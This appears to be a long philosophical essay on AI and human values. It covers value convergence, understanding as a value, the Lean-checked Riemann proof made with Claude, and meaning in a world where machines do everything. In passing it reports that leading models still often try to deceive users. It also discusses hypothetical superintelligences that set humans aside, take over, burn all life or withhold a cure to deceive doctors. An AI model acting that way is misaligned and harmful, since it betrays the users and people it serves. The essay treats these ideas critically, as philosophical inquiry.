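In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to kindness. They suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another and did so by imagining themselves in the other's place, using their own brains as a model. They came to feel some of what they imagined, which is why we wince when somebody drops a rock on their toe. A machine that learns to predict people does not start with a body or brain like ours, so it has to learn about human pain from external evidence rather than by using itself as a model.

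Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the Christian belief in the equality of souls helped to end slavery, and that people might not otherwise have reached the same moral view. More knowledge can settle some disputes. When it became clear that leaded petrol was damaging children's brains, politicians who disagreed about regulation could agree to act, but only because they all already wanted to prevent such harm.

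Their account of empathy is a guess, as they acknowledge, and language models may pick up some of our values from human writing without repeating our evolution. In *Dialogue*, an exchange published in 2026, the AI researcher davidad says he thinks leading models have grasped what it means to be good, because the most efficient way to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and correcting them. Gabriel Alfour disagrees, and says that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people phrase the question. Davidad bases his view largely on long conversations with the models. A machine may also understand goodness well without acting on it, since davidad concedes that the models still often try to deceive their users.

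### Mulgan's argument that convergence would be no comfort

Mulgan accepts that a machine could be extremely effective without being rational in Kant's sense. But he thinks anyone who wants a machine to look after people reliably should take Kant seriously.

1. To benefit us reliably, a superintelligence would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals, pleasures and relationships. It would therefore have to be a rational agent.
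2. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps it to achieve whatever else it wants.
3. A superintelligence would not be satisfied with our shallow understanding of the universe.
4. A deeper understanding might reveal a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of values beyond any particular creature.
5. That knowledge might change the desires of every rational agent, so that each freely gave up its earlier goals.
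6. Nothing guarantees that the new values would favour humans.

Mulgan argues that a superintelligence might discover a God who has no interest in us, a possibility he also explores in a book on cosmic purpose. He therefore calls it anthropocentric to assume, as people tend to, that a machine which discovered the true purpose of the universe would be good to us. Even a machine designed to be friendly might conclude that humans don't matter and reluctantly set us aside.

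The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. A machine that wanted knowledge only as a means would stop investigating when the answers no longer helped it, although one that planned to fill billions of galaxies with titanium cubes might need to understand the universe very deeply. The fifth step is also open to objection, because a machine that suspected a discovery would change its goals would have a reason not to make it, just as Gandhi has a reason to refuse the first pill. But the machine might not see the danger in time. Mulgan claims only that all this could happen, and that we can't rule it out until we understand the universe ourselves.

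He adds that trying to build a friendly superintelligence might leave us worse off than not trying, since a machine that never reflected on its values would never discover that we don't matter. That is true only if the unreflective machine's goal happened to be harmless, because a paperclip maximiser could use us as raw material without ever concluding that we don't matter.

### Whether we could learn what it had learned

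If Kant's followers are right, a superintelligence's values would rest on reasons that it might be able to teach us. Because we are rational agents too, those reasons should also move us if we could follow them. If the machine had sound reasons for thinking that humans don't matter, anyone who fully understood them would have to agree, however unwelcome the conclusion.

If values are products of training, there may be no reasons behind them that could be taught to us. When a machine wants programs to use memory elegantly, an engineer might be able to state that value exactly and identify the stage of training that produced it, but still not see what is good about it. Similarly, we can learn that a man is terrified of buttons because he choked on one as a child, without finding buttons frightening ourselves.

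Land's machine would be easier to sympathise with, because many people value thinking for its own sake. We could see the point of its aim even if we couldn't follow any of its thoughts.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor takes a position between Bostrom's and Land's. She argues that intelligence changes values without making them all converge, partly because a mind expresses its values in terms of what it believes exists. A sailor who longs to reach the edge of the world has to reconsider that wish when he learns that the Earth is round. He might decide that he really wanted to go as far as possible from home, or to see what nobody had seen, and his original wish doesn't determine which. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate a goal from one picture of the world to another. If she is right, people might understand a new machine's values quite well and then lose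 track of them as it learned more, even though nobody had given it a different goal.

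## Understanding as a value and human-centred valuing

Some people who expect machines to outgrow human values don't regret it, because they think the best thing human beings do is understand the world, and that machines will do it better. Others think we are entitled to care more about people than about how much of the universe is understood.

### The argument from understanding

Understanding something means grasping why it is so and how its parts connect, not just knowing that it is true.

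1. Understanding is good in itself, and not only for what people can do with it.
2. It does not matter who has it.
3. Minds greater than ours will have more of it.
4. So what matters can continue, and grow, without humans.

The British scientist James Lovelock gave a version of this in his book *Novacene* (2019). In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), adapted from the book, he calls humans the "sole understanders of the cosmos" and says that our reign is nearly over. His cyborgs are electronic beings that design and build themselves and need not contain any flesh. He expects them to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He thinks they may see us much as we see plants, and their scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. He thinks we should feel proud as well as sad, because we will have prepared the way for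 them, as the first organisms to live on sunlight did for later life.

Lovelock also tells his readers not to be afraid, since the cyborgs will at first need plants and animals to keep the Earth cool. This reassurance does not follow from his argument, whose conclusion would be the same if the cyborgs found another way to cool the planet and let us die out. He ends by suggesting that the final aim of intelligent life may be to turn the cosmos into information. But information differs from understanding, since a universe could be full of information and contain nobody who understood anything.

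The American writer and podcaster Daniel Faggella thinks understanding is not enough. In his essays on a "worthy successor", he argues that the proper goal of advanced AI is a mind so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Such a mind would have to be conscious, so an unconscious machine that understood all of physics would not qualify. A worthy successor would also have to keep developing new powers, of which a better understanding of nature is only one. Faggella compares humanity to a torch and these growing powers to its flame, which he values more.

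Elon Musk starts from the same value but hopes for a different result. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that an AI that cared about this would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. His argument assumes that an AI would value curiosity for its own sake, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. Being interesting would also give humans little protection. An entomologist may find beetles fascinating and still kill them for a collection, and an AI that had learned all it could from eight billion people might keep only a few hundred.

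### What follows from the premises

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If understanding is good in itself, it is one good thing among others, such as friendship and a child's recovery from a fever. To conclude that "what matters" can continue without humans, we would also need the premise that little or nothing else matters. Without it, the argument shows only that one thing of value could outlast us. People who knew an asteroid was about to hit could take a little comfort in that and still regard the impact as a catastrophe.

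The argument also would not justify replacing us. A hospital must not evict its less intelligent patients to make room for a brilliant physicist, even if the physicist would understand more than all of them together.

The premise that it does not matter who understands can also be read in two ways. The first is that it matters only that someone understands a given thing. Once one oceanographer has worked out why high tide comes about twice a day although the Moon passes overhead only once, a schoolgirl who comes to understand it too adds nothing of value in itself. The second is that every mind's understanding counts equally. The schoolgirl then adds something, but humanity's share of the total could become negligible. If machines understood a million times as much as all of humanity, the loss of every human being would reduce the total by about one part in a million.

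The premise is still fair-minded in one respect. If Martians had worked out the tides on some other planet before we worked out ours, their understanding would not be worth less just because they weren't human. People who want to give human beings special weight need to answer this argument.

### Three claims about human importance

Human-centred valuing means valuing from a human standpoint and giving human lives special weight, whether or not humans have a special place in the universe. These are three separate claims, but critics often attack human-centred valuing as if it were only a belief about our place in the universe.

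- Humans matter to the cosmos. The universe, or something behind it, has a stake in what happens to us.
- Humans matter to humans. We care about one another, and about humanity, in a way that we do not care about everything else.
- We always value things from a human standpoint, since we have no other, even when the things we value are not human.

A man who believes that his daughter has no cosmic importance will still run into a burning house to save her. Valuing things from a human standpoint also does not stop us from caring about other creatures. A woman who leaves her money to a bat sanctuary cares about the bats, even though her ideas of what is worth saving are human.

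The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended human-centred valuing in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He thought the cosmos has no point of view, so humans can be neither important nor unimportant to it. He argued that people who conclude from the night sky that their lives are insignificant are still measuring themselves against a cosmic scheme they no longer believe in. If there is no such scheme, our activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view.

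This does not refute the argument from understanding, but it means its supporters can't claim to speak for the universe. When Lovelock tells us to feel proud of our successors, he is a human appealing to other humans, who may reply that they care more about their grandchildren. He also appeals to a cosmic purpose, citing the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler for the idea that the universe may exist to produce intelligent life. That would give humans a part in its plan, but only a temporary one that, by his account, is nearly finished.

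Religious believers can hold that humans matter to the cosmos without basing our importance on our abilities. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic teaching grounds human worth in the belief that God made people in his image. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, concludes that a person's worth does not depend on skills or intellectual achievements. On this view, a newborn baby, who understands almost nothing, has as much worth as a professor, and a machine that understood more than either could not reduce that worth.

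Thomas Aquinas complicates this, because he located the image of God chiefly in the human intellect, which might suggest that a greater intellect would be a better likeness. One answer is that the image consists in a relationship that God chose to have with human beings, which no being can earn through intelligence. Only believers will accept that answer, but people without a religion can agree that human worth does not depend on intelligence.

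### The charge of species bias

Critics reply that giving human beings special weight is mere prejudice. Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their book's online supplement. Richard Sutton, who pioneered training AI systems through rewards, asked his listeners to imagine that AI systems take over and kill us all. "Is it so bad?" he asked, and he called it arrogant to think that our form of life should last forever. The New York Times reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page, during an argument, called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against the digital life of the future.

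The word "speciesism" implies that preferring one's own species is like racism. Williams thought the comparison failed. He observed that racists seldom give a man's skin colour as their whole reason. They feel the need for a further one, so they add, falsely, that people like him are stupid or dishonest. But when someone pulls a stranger out of a river and says "it was a human being", nobody expects a further reason. This correctly describes how people reason, but it doesn't show that they reason well, since some racists do treat "he's one of ours" as reason enough.

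Williams then imagined that aliens arrive who are wiser than we are, benevolent and fair. They know human history well, and they conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. Some people find this reasoning persuasive and want to help. Williams thought the right thing to ask these people would be "Which side are you on?" He took this to show that loyalty to one's species makes sense as an ethical idea, just as loyalty to a people or a culture does.

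Williams's story shows that we could resist such aliens without being confused, and without first proving that we are better than they are. It doesn't show that resisting them would be right, since loyalty has often kept people fighting on the wrong side. The aliens in the story also want us gone. If they were content to live beside us, someone could be entirely loyal to humanity and still admire their physics. The loyalty Williams describes doesn't require us to despise what the aliens know or to wish they knew less. His example is therefore a reason against making way for greater minds, but it leaves open whether their understanding has value.

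Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of bias differently. They say they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors, and that humanity should build a superintelligence some day. They oppose rushing to build one because they expect the result to care about no one, including them and other machines. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns every living thing for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are extremely intricate and no two are alike, but there is no audience, because the AI has no feelings and took itself apart long ago.

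The AI would have needed an excellent understanding of physics to build all that. People who like Lovelock's picture but are appalled by this one must have been counting on something besides understanding, perhaps a mind that felt some wonder at what it had learned. Faggella addresses that concern by requiring consciousness.

### How a proof can be certain when nobody understands it

Mathematics now offers a real test of the idea that it does not matter who understands. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one straight line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the count of prime numbers is always close to a known formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines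 of Lean, a computer language.

In Lean every term has an exact definition, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the kernel does this "without concern for how those steps were conceived". Given that every multiple of four is even and that twelve is a multiple of four, the kernel will accept that twelve is even. It would also accept that Bob is a blick, given that every glorp is a blick and that Bob is a glorp. The check doesn't require any understanding of what a number is. If all the steps pass, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is.

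*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed, eight days earlier, a few ways the certainty could still fail. The formal statement might not match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The code might not run, or it might prove something else, for instance because somebody had quietly changed a definition. It might also exploit a bug in Lean itself.

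Volunteers dealt with all four within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities set out the results in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had run the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, so a bug in one program could not alone have let a mistake through. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one of these independent programs went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors.

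Nobody had to follow the argument at any stage. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that no human has read the 17 million lines, and quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that Alpöge himself says he does not fully understand the proof.

He did not publish an ordinary paper with it. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure, but a few days later he said it had been a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Reading that at fifty pages a day would take more than three years.

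Much of that length was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 300,000 lines, and a compact edition of about 76,000. But readers can still fail to understand a proof that is short enough to read. By then Rubinstein, working with Claude and two other AI systems, had written a 265-page guide to the original proof. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality, and the inequality from thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves.

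The proof also added relatively little certainty. As Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, hardly anyone had thought the hypothesis was false, and computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion cases. Mathematicians had mainly hoped to learn why it was true, and they do not know yet.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

The American mathematician William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians really want understanding rather than a collection of answers. He remarked that people who first get hold of a computer may print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then find that they have no use for it. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The proof was controversial, but Thurston thought that few of the people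 who objected doubted the result, and that they wanted to know why four colours are enough.

*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) extends the point to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof in 1990, mathematicians would have known the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's work important.

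Thurston had a personal reason for arguing this way. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example when they criticised mathematicians who announce results without full proofs. They called it "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints" (quoted in *Mathematical Illustration*, 2026). In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they answered that Thurston, a mathematician of extraordinary power, might understand things well enough by informal means but should be careful about assuming that others could.

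Another event in November 2026 supports their caution. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, and McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and a crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis it was supposed to prove. People could follow much of Masullo's proof even though it was wrong, while nobody could follow Alpöge's, which was certain. Feeling that we understand something can mislead us, so anyone who values understanding has a reason to value proof checkers too.

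However, a computer check of a formal proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result about fluids does not match the written proof. A reader could find the written proof illuminating, see that a computer had verified "the proof", and not realise that the computer had checked a different argument.

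The French mathematician David Bessis thinks that proving theorems was never the most valuable part of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he gives an example from his own career. He had an idea for a theorem that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and inventing the language to state it. He never submitted his paper on it to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He credits that success to his earlier work on the definitions.

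Bessis argues that mathematicians could reward theorems and still get understanding, because until recently nobody could solve a famous problem without finding new ideas on the way. AI systems can now produce proofs without those ideas. He quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found that human authors working on a set of research problems from early 2026 often invented useful new terms and objects, while the AI models "usually just plow ahead". The models have improved a great deal since then, and Claude has helped to shorten and explain its own proof. Even so, Alpöge says the lesson of his result is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

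### Whether it matters who understands

So far mathematicians have not settled for a certified proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that three days after the certification, three of them proposed an open collaboration whose aims include a proof that people can read. The natural explanation is that human understanding matters to them, but two others are possible, and neither conflicts with the argument from understanding.

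One possibility is that nobody, including Claude, understands the proof yet. Lovelock would then have the same reason as Thurston to think something was missing. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search with which Deep Blue beat Kasparov (Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*). Pagel, a mathematician, insists that nobody could solve problems like this by brute force, and says the AI systems work more like a research team, proposing a strategy and breaking the problem into smaller claims. Even if she is right, a team can complete a proof without any member understanding all of it.

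The other explanation is that understanding is useful. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* calls the gap between certifying a proof and understanding it an "understanding debt", and says that mathematicians owe it because methods spread only through minds. Unless someone sees why the central construction works, nobody can apply it to the next problem. But the minds may not have to be human. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related problems, though its result still depends on three published theorems.

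A better test would remove both explanations. Suppose a later version of Claude understands the proof completely. It can say which ideas the argument depends on and how it would fail without them, and it applies those ideas to new problems by itself. It would explain the proof to anyone who asked, but nobody asks. Someone who cares only that the truth is understood would find nothing missing here.

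Thurston would have said that a great deal was missing, but his definitions assume that the understanding must be human. He described mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". If the definition referred to minds instead of humans, Claude would be a mathematician and mathematics would be thriving. Bessis comes closer to giving a reason why the understanding must be human. He thinks mathematics is a game with symbols that are meaningless in themselves, and people play it because they gradually develop a feeling for what the symbols represent, which he calls a product of our neural architecture. That would explain why a proof in a computer file means nothing until somebody makes sense of it, but it does not show that this requires a human brain.

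### The good of one's own grasp

The more convincing objection is that people want to understand things for themselves. A retired fisherman who has wondered all his life why there are two high tides a day would not be satisfied to hear that the harbour master knows. He can use the harbour master's knowledge to decide when to take his boat out, because for that purpose it doesn't matter who has the knowledge. But he also wants to understand the tides himself, and nobody else can do that for him.

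The harbour master can explain the tides to the fisherman, though. The Moon pulls hardest on the water nearest to it and least on the water farthest away, so the sea bulges on both sides of the Earth, and most harbours pass through both bulges each day. The fisherman now has the understanding he wanted because someone else understood first. A machine's understanding may likewise be the best help a person ever gets in understanding something, but it cannot replace the person's own.

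Understanding can therefore be a human-centred value. A person may care about understanding things herself, and about other people's chances of doing so, just as she cares about her own friendships and theirs. She can hold this value without thinking that human understanding has cosmic importance. She can also accept that a conscious machine's understanding would be good, but deny that it makes up for her own loss of understanding.

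Understanding something is easily confused with being the first or only person to understand it, which is a good that machines do threaten. People can tell which they want by imagining that a machine gave them a perfect explanation tomorrow. If they would be crushed rather than delighted, they wanted at least partly to be first. McBurnett quotes Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who compare credit for theorems to the money in a city that pays in gold, until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Credit loses its value when proofs become plentiful, but understanding the tides is worth as much to the fisherman when everyone in the village understands them too.

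People are also unlikely to run out of things to understand. In a reply to a discouraged student, which Bessis reprints, Thurston wrote that we all understand a few things clearly and have murky ideas of many more. This would still be true of us if a machine knew everything.

Ted Chiang's short story "The Evolution of Human Science", which first appeared in *Nature* in 2000, describes a world in which most people can no longer understand new science. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to it. Enhanced people called metahumans now make all the discoveries and share them through a kind of direct transfer between brains, which ordinary humans cannot receive. Human scientists instead interpret metahuman work, puzzling over rough translations of papers and taking devices apart to see how they work.

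Critics in the story call this a waste of time, like research into smelting bronze when steel tools are freely available. The editor answers that the comparison would be fair only if humans were competing with metahumans, and they are not. He adds that human interpreters may notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment that would gradually make an adult as intelligent as a metahuman. This defence depends on what the work might produce. People who value their own understanding have a simpler defence, because they would think an interpreter who finally understood a metahuman paper had gained something even if it never led to a treatment.

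The mathematicians now explaining the Riemann proof resemble Chiang's interpreters, except that the machine is helping them. McBurnett lists a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced with Claude. The account states exactly which steps are taken on trust. Even with such help, people may have to accept understanding some results only partly or not at all.

The two ways of valuing understanding also imply different priorities for machines. If only the total matters, a machine that can prove a new theorem in an afternoon should do that rather than spend a month explaining the last one to us. By contrast, Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition and for finding a theorem's right proof. He expects proofs to pile up faster than anyone can write them up readably, a condition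 he calls "proof indigestion". He thinks AI's record as an explainer is mixed so far, because it tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones.

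## What can make a life meaningful when human effort is not needed

A mathematician who wants to understand theorems for herself will still have plenty to do after a machine has proved them all. Whether that would make her life meaningful depends on what gives any life meaning, and philosophers disagree about that. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) sorts the non-religious theories by whether meaning comes from a person's attitudes, the worth of what the person does, or both. Other philosophers have written about achievement, which many people would name first if asked what they had done with their lives.

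### Four accounts of meaning and three lives

Subjectivists think that caring about something is enough to make a life meaningful. In 1970 the American philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods had taken pity on Sisyphus and given him a craving to roll stones. The task would be as pointless as before, but Sisyphus would find it fulfilling, so on a subjectivist theory his life would have meaning.

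Objectivists think that some activities are worthwhile regardless of how anyone feels about them. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks an important part of a meaningful life is aiming for what is good and producing some of it. Caring about the result can add meaning, but a nurse who felt nothing for her patients would still find some meaning in her life through curing them.

Susan Wolf argues that meaning requires caring about something worth caring about. In her words, "meaning in life arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", provided that the person can do something about it. A man who lovingly copies out telephone directories cares about something that doesn't deserve it. A bored heir who pays for a hospital and never thinks about it has done something worthwhile, but he doesn't care about it.

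Gwen Bradford writes about achievement, which is narrower than meaning. She holds that an achievement is a difficult process that produces its result through the person's own competence. Climbing a cliff can be an achievement, but taking the cable car is too easy to count, and winning the lottery involves no competence.

Suppose a superintelligence can raise children, prove theorems and treat the sick better than any human, and anyone may use it for free. The table shows what a mother, a research mathematician and a doctor would keep or lose under each account of meaning.

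| Source of meaning | Mother | Mathematician | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about what one does (subjectivist) | Keeps it as long as she loves her child | Keeps it if she loves the work, but not if she only loved being first | Keeps it only if she can care about a skill nobody needs |
| Producing something good (Metz) | Keeps it if part of the good is the bond itself | Loses new theorems, but keeps her own understanding | Loses it, because patients do better without her |
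| Loving something worthwhile and acting on it (Wolf) | Keeps it if the bond is worthwhile in itself | Keeps it if understanding known theorems is worthwhile enough | Still loves healing, but has nobody to heal |
| Doing something difficult well (Bradford) | Keeps it unless she hands over the hard parts | Keeps it if she works without the machine | Loses it, unless she practises on simulated patients |

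The doctor loses the most. Medicine is for the patient's benefit, and the machine is better at it than she is, so a patient she insists on treating herself runs a greater risk of dying. Her loss doesn't depend on the doubtful premise that a good deed counts only if nobody else would have done it. If two lifeguards are on duty and one pulls a child out of the sea, she has saved the child's life, even though her colleague would have done so a moment later. The doctor can't defend her work in this way, because her patient would be safer with the machine.

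A mathematician who spends three years on a theorem that a machine proved in an afternoon harms nobody, but she loses the chance of discovery. How much that matters depends on whether being first has value. The philosopher Harvey Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as the "grand prizes of life", but in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025) he doubts that it does. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about.

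The example works only because the alien never gave us penicillin. A superintelligence would give it to us, so a Fleming born into its world would neither discover it first nor save anyone by discovering it. The example therefore applies to the mathematician only if her work achieves something the machine can't provide, such as her own understanding of a proof.

Lederman thinks that service, work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself, and that its end would be a real loss. But he finds it narcissistic to lament the end of disease because it deprives somebody of the chance to be a hero. That seems right as a judgement about which world is better, but a firefighter can be sincerely glad that there are no more fires and still not know what to do with himself.

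### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom wrote *Deep Utopia* as a series of lectures that an older version of himself gives over a week, with students interrupting. He tries out more ideas than he defends. He assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, and that technology has solved every practical problem it can solve.

Bostrom calls it shallow redundancy when machines do all the paid work, and he considers this a relatively superficial problem. Children and retired people already live without jobs, and nobody regards them as failures. Everyone else would need a culture that taught them to enjoy things like conversation, sport, art and the natural world.

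Deep redundancy would also affect people's spare time, because much of what they do in it is a means to something else. A man might lift weights for his health, study Italian to talk to his wife's parents, and spend his Saturdays looking for a sofa. Tiny robots could condition his muscles while he sleeps, an AI system could edit his brain so that he woke up speaking Italian, and another could choose a sofa to suit his taste. He might still enjoy all three activities, but he would no longer have a practical reason to do them. When this is true of almost everything people do, they have reached the post-instrumental condition.

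Learning might require human effort for longer than other activities. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom tells the writer Johnathan Bi what installing a skill directly in someone's brain would involve. A machine would have to read the connections between the person's brain cells, possibly trillions of them, and work out what they store. It would then have to change them without damaging what the person already knew or altering their personality too much. Bostrom thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until then the best way to learn is the traditional one of reading, thinking and talking.

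Human nature would become "fully malleable", so people could change what they want and how they feel. Anyone who was bored could remove the boredom. Bostrom thinks a life could still be extremely boring even if the person living it never felt bored. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). As Chace recounts in a review, Peer has rewired his brain so that he exults in carving perfect chair legs, and he still exults after carving hundreds of thousands of them.

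Peer resembles Taylor's contented Sisyphus, and he is a problem for subjectivists. If caring about something is enough, a small change to the brain could make any life meaningful, and Peer's would be among the most meaningful ever lived. People who find that hard to accept have a reason to agree with Wolf that what a person cares about must be worth caring about. A subjectivist could reply that only some kinds of caring count, such as those that grew out of the rest of a person's life, and that Peer's passion for chair legs did not.

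Critics have also questioned whose lives the book is about. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom assumes the values of academics in rich Western societies and has little to offer people who care about honour or about having vast numbers of descendants. Arena Magazine objects that people who could live in such a world would choose to change their biology and desires. These may be good forecasts of the distant future, but the first people to live in a solved world would have grown up before it existed and would bring their old values with them.

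### Pleasure and appreciation

Bostrom names five things that could still make life worth living: pleasure, the texture of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties. He calls them "five rings of defence", according to Cuthbertson's newspaper interview with him, *AI and the meaning of life* (2024).

Pleasure would be the easiest to supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a walk in the woods at sunrise that combined the joy of a first child's birth with the excitement Einstein felt at his first glimpse of relativity. Technology could also supply the feeling of meaning, since some people already call a drug trip the most meaningful experience of their lives. The reviewer therefore thinks the danger is that people would feel their lives were full and be wrong. Nozick made the same point with his experience machine.

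Bostrom uses "texture" to mean the richness of an experience, as opposed to how pleasant it is. People with enhanced minds might enjoy works of art that we could no more appreciate than a tree frog could appreciate Shakespeare. They might eventually run out of profound truths and great books, but Bostrom observes that other pleasures can be enjoyed again and again. Someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier.

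He accepts that on Metz's theory these lives would be short of meaning, because people whose efforts were redundant would produce nothing of value. He replies that they could still direct themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, which they would have more opportunity to do in a solved world, and he asks why that should not be enough. In his own theory, a meaningful life has a purpose that takes up much time and energy and reaches beyond everyday concerns. Virtuously appreciating what is good can be such a purpose.

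A follower of Metz could answer that the lifeguard differs from the people cheering on the beach. Cheering has some worth, and a person who felt nothing while watching would be lacking in character. But if every human being only cheered, a kind of life that people admire would have disappeared.

Bostrom also argues that the pleasures and beauties of such a world might compensate for any shortage of meaning. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, in a review of Bostrom's book, points out that this argument needs an account of how to weigh one kind of value against another, which Bostrom does not supply. The argument is also about whether life would be good overall, so someone could accept it and still think those lives would be less meaningful than ours.

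### Games and artificial purposes

People can keep doing activities they value for their own sake, even when there is no practical reason to do them. A woman who sings because she loves singing can go on singing. Many people also want something to aim at, and artificial purposes supply that. Someone who decides to run a marathon, though nothing requires her to, has given herself a reason to get up at six and train.

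In *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Suits (1978) argued that games belong at the center of any utopia. He defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates.

1. The player tries to bring about a result that anyone could describe without mentioning the game: the ball is in the hole.
2. She uses only the means that the rules allow, so she hits the ball with a club.
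3. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
4. She accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

The definition covers much more than ordinary games. Lederman includes Amundsen's and Scott's expeditions to the South Pole and prefers the name "artificial projects". Mountaineers already climb when they could hire a helicopter, because they wouldn't feel that they had climbed the mountain if they flew. On Bradford's account, neither the helicopter nor a machine that could put them on the summit in a second would lessen their achievement if they climbed anyway, because the climb would be just as hard.

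Games seem to lack stakes. If a marathon runner drops out at the tenth mile, nobody suffers, whereas a doctor who walks out of an operation could kill the patient. This seems a better objection to games than that they are optional, since marrying and learning the cello are optional too, and that doesn't make them trivial. Bostrom suggests creating stakes by having one person pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber would then have somebody to save from sadness, and the person making the pledge would be helping by giving the climber a purpose. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten finds this gimmicky and prefers the example of a team playing in a competition that its community cares about. If the team lost, its supporters' disappointment would be real, and nobody would have arranged it to give the players something to do.

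Bostrom briefly mentions places without rescue machines, where danger would also be real. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. The reviewer asks what should happen if she lay at the bottom shouting that she regretted her choice. A safe word that summoned help would solve the problem, but it would remove the risk she went there to find.

People can pursue artificial purposes without deceiving themselves, despite the worry that a runner must treat her finishing time as important while knowing that it is not. A chess player knows that checkmate is worth nothing outside the game and wants it anyway. She has chosen to want it for the afternoon, which requires no false belief. She would be deceiving herself if she came to believe that someone's life depended on the result. A superintelligence that withheld a cure so that doctors could go on feeling useful would similarly deceive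 them about whether their work was needed, and it would harm their patients.

Games might also become less interesting as people learned more about them. The reviewer imagines a computer that could always predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift next year from his genes and training schedule. The gold medal would go to whoever missed the fewest training sessions. Such predictions would spoil the suspense, and perhaps the sport, but they would diminish the achievement much less, because the lifter would still have to lift the weight.

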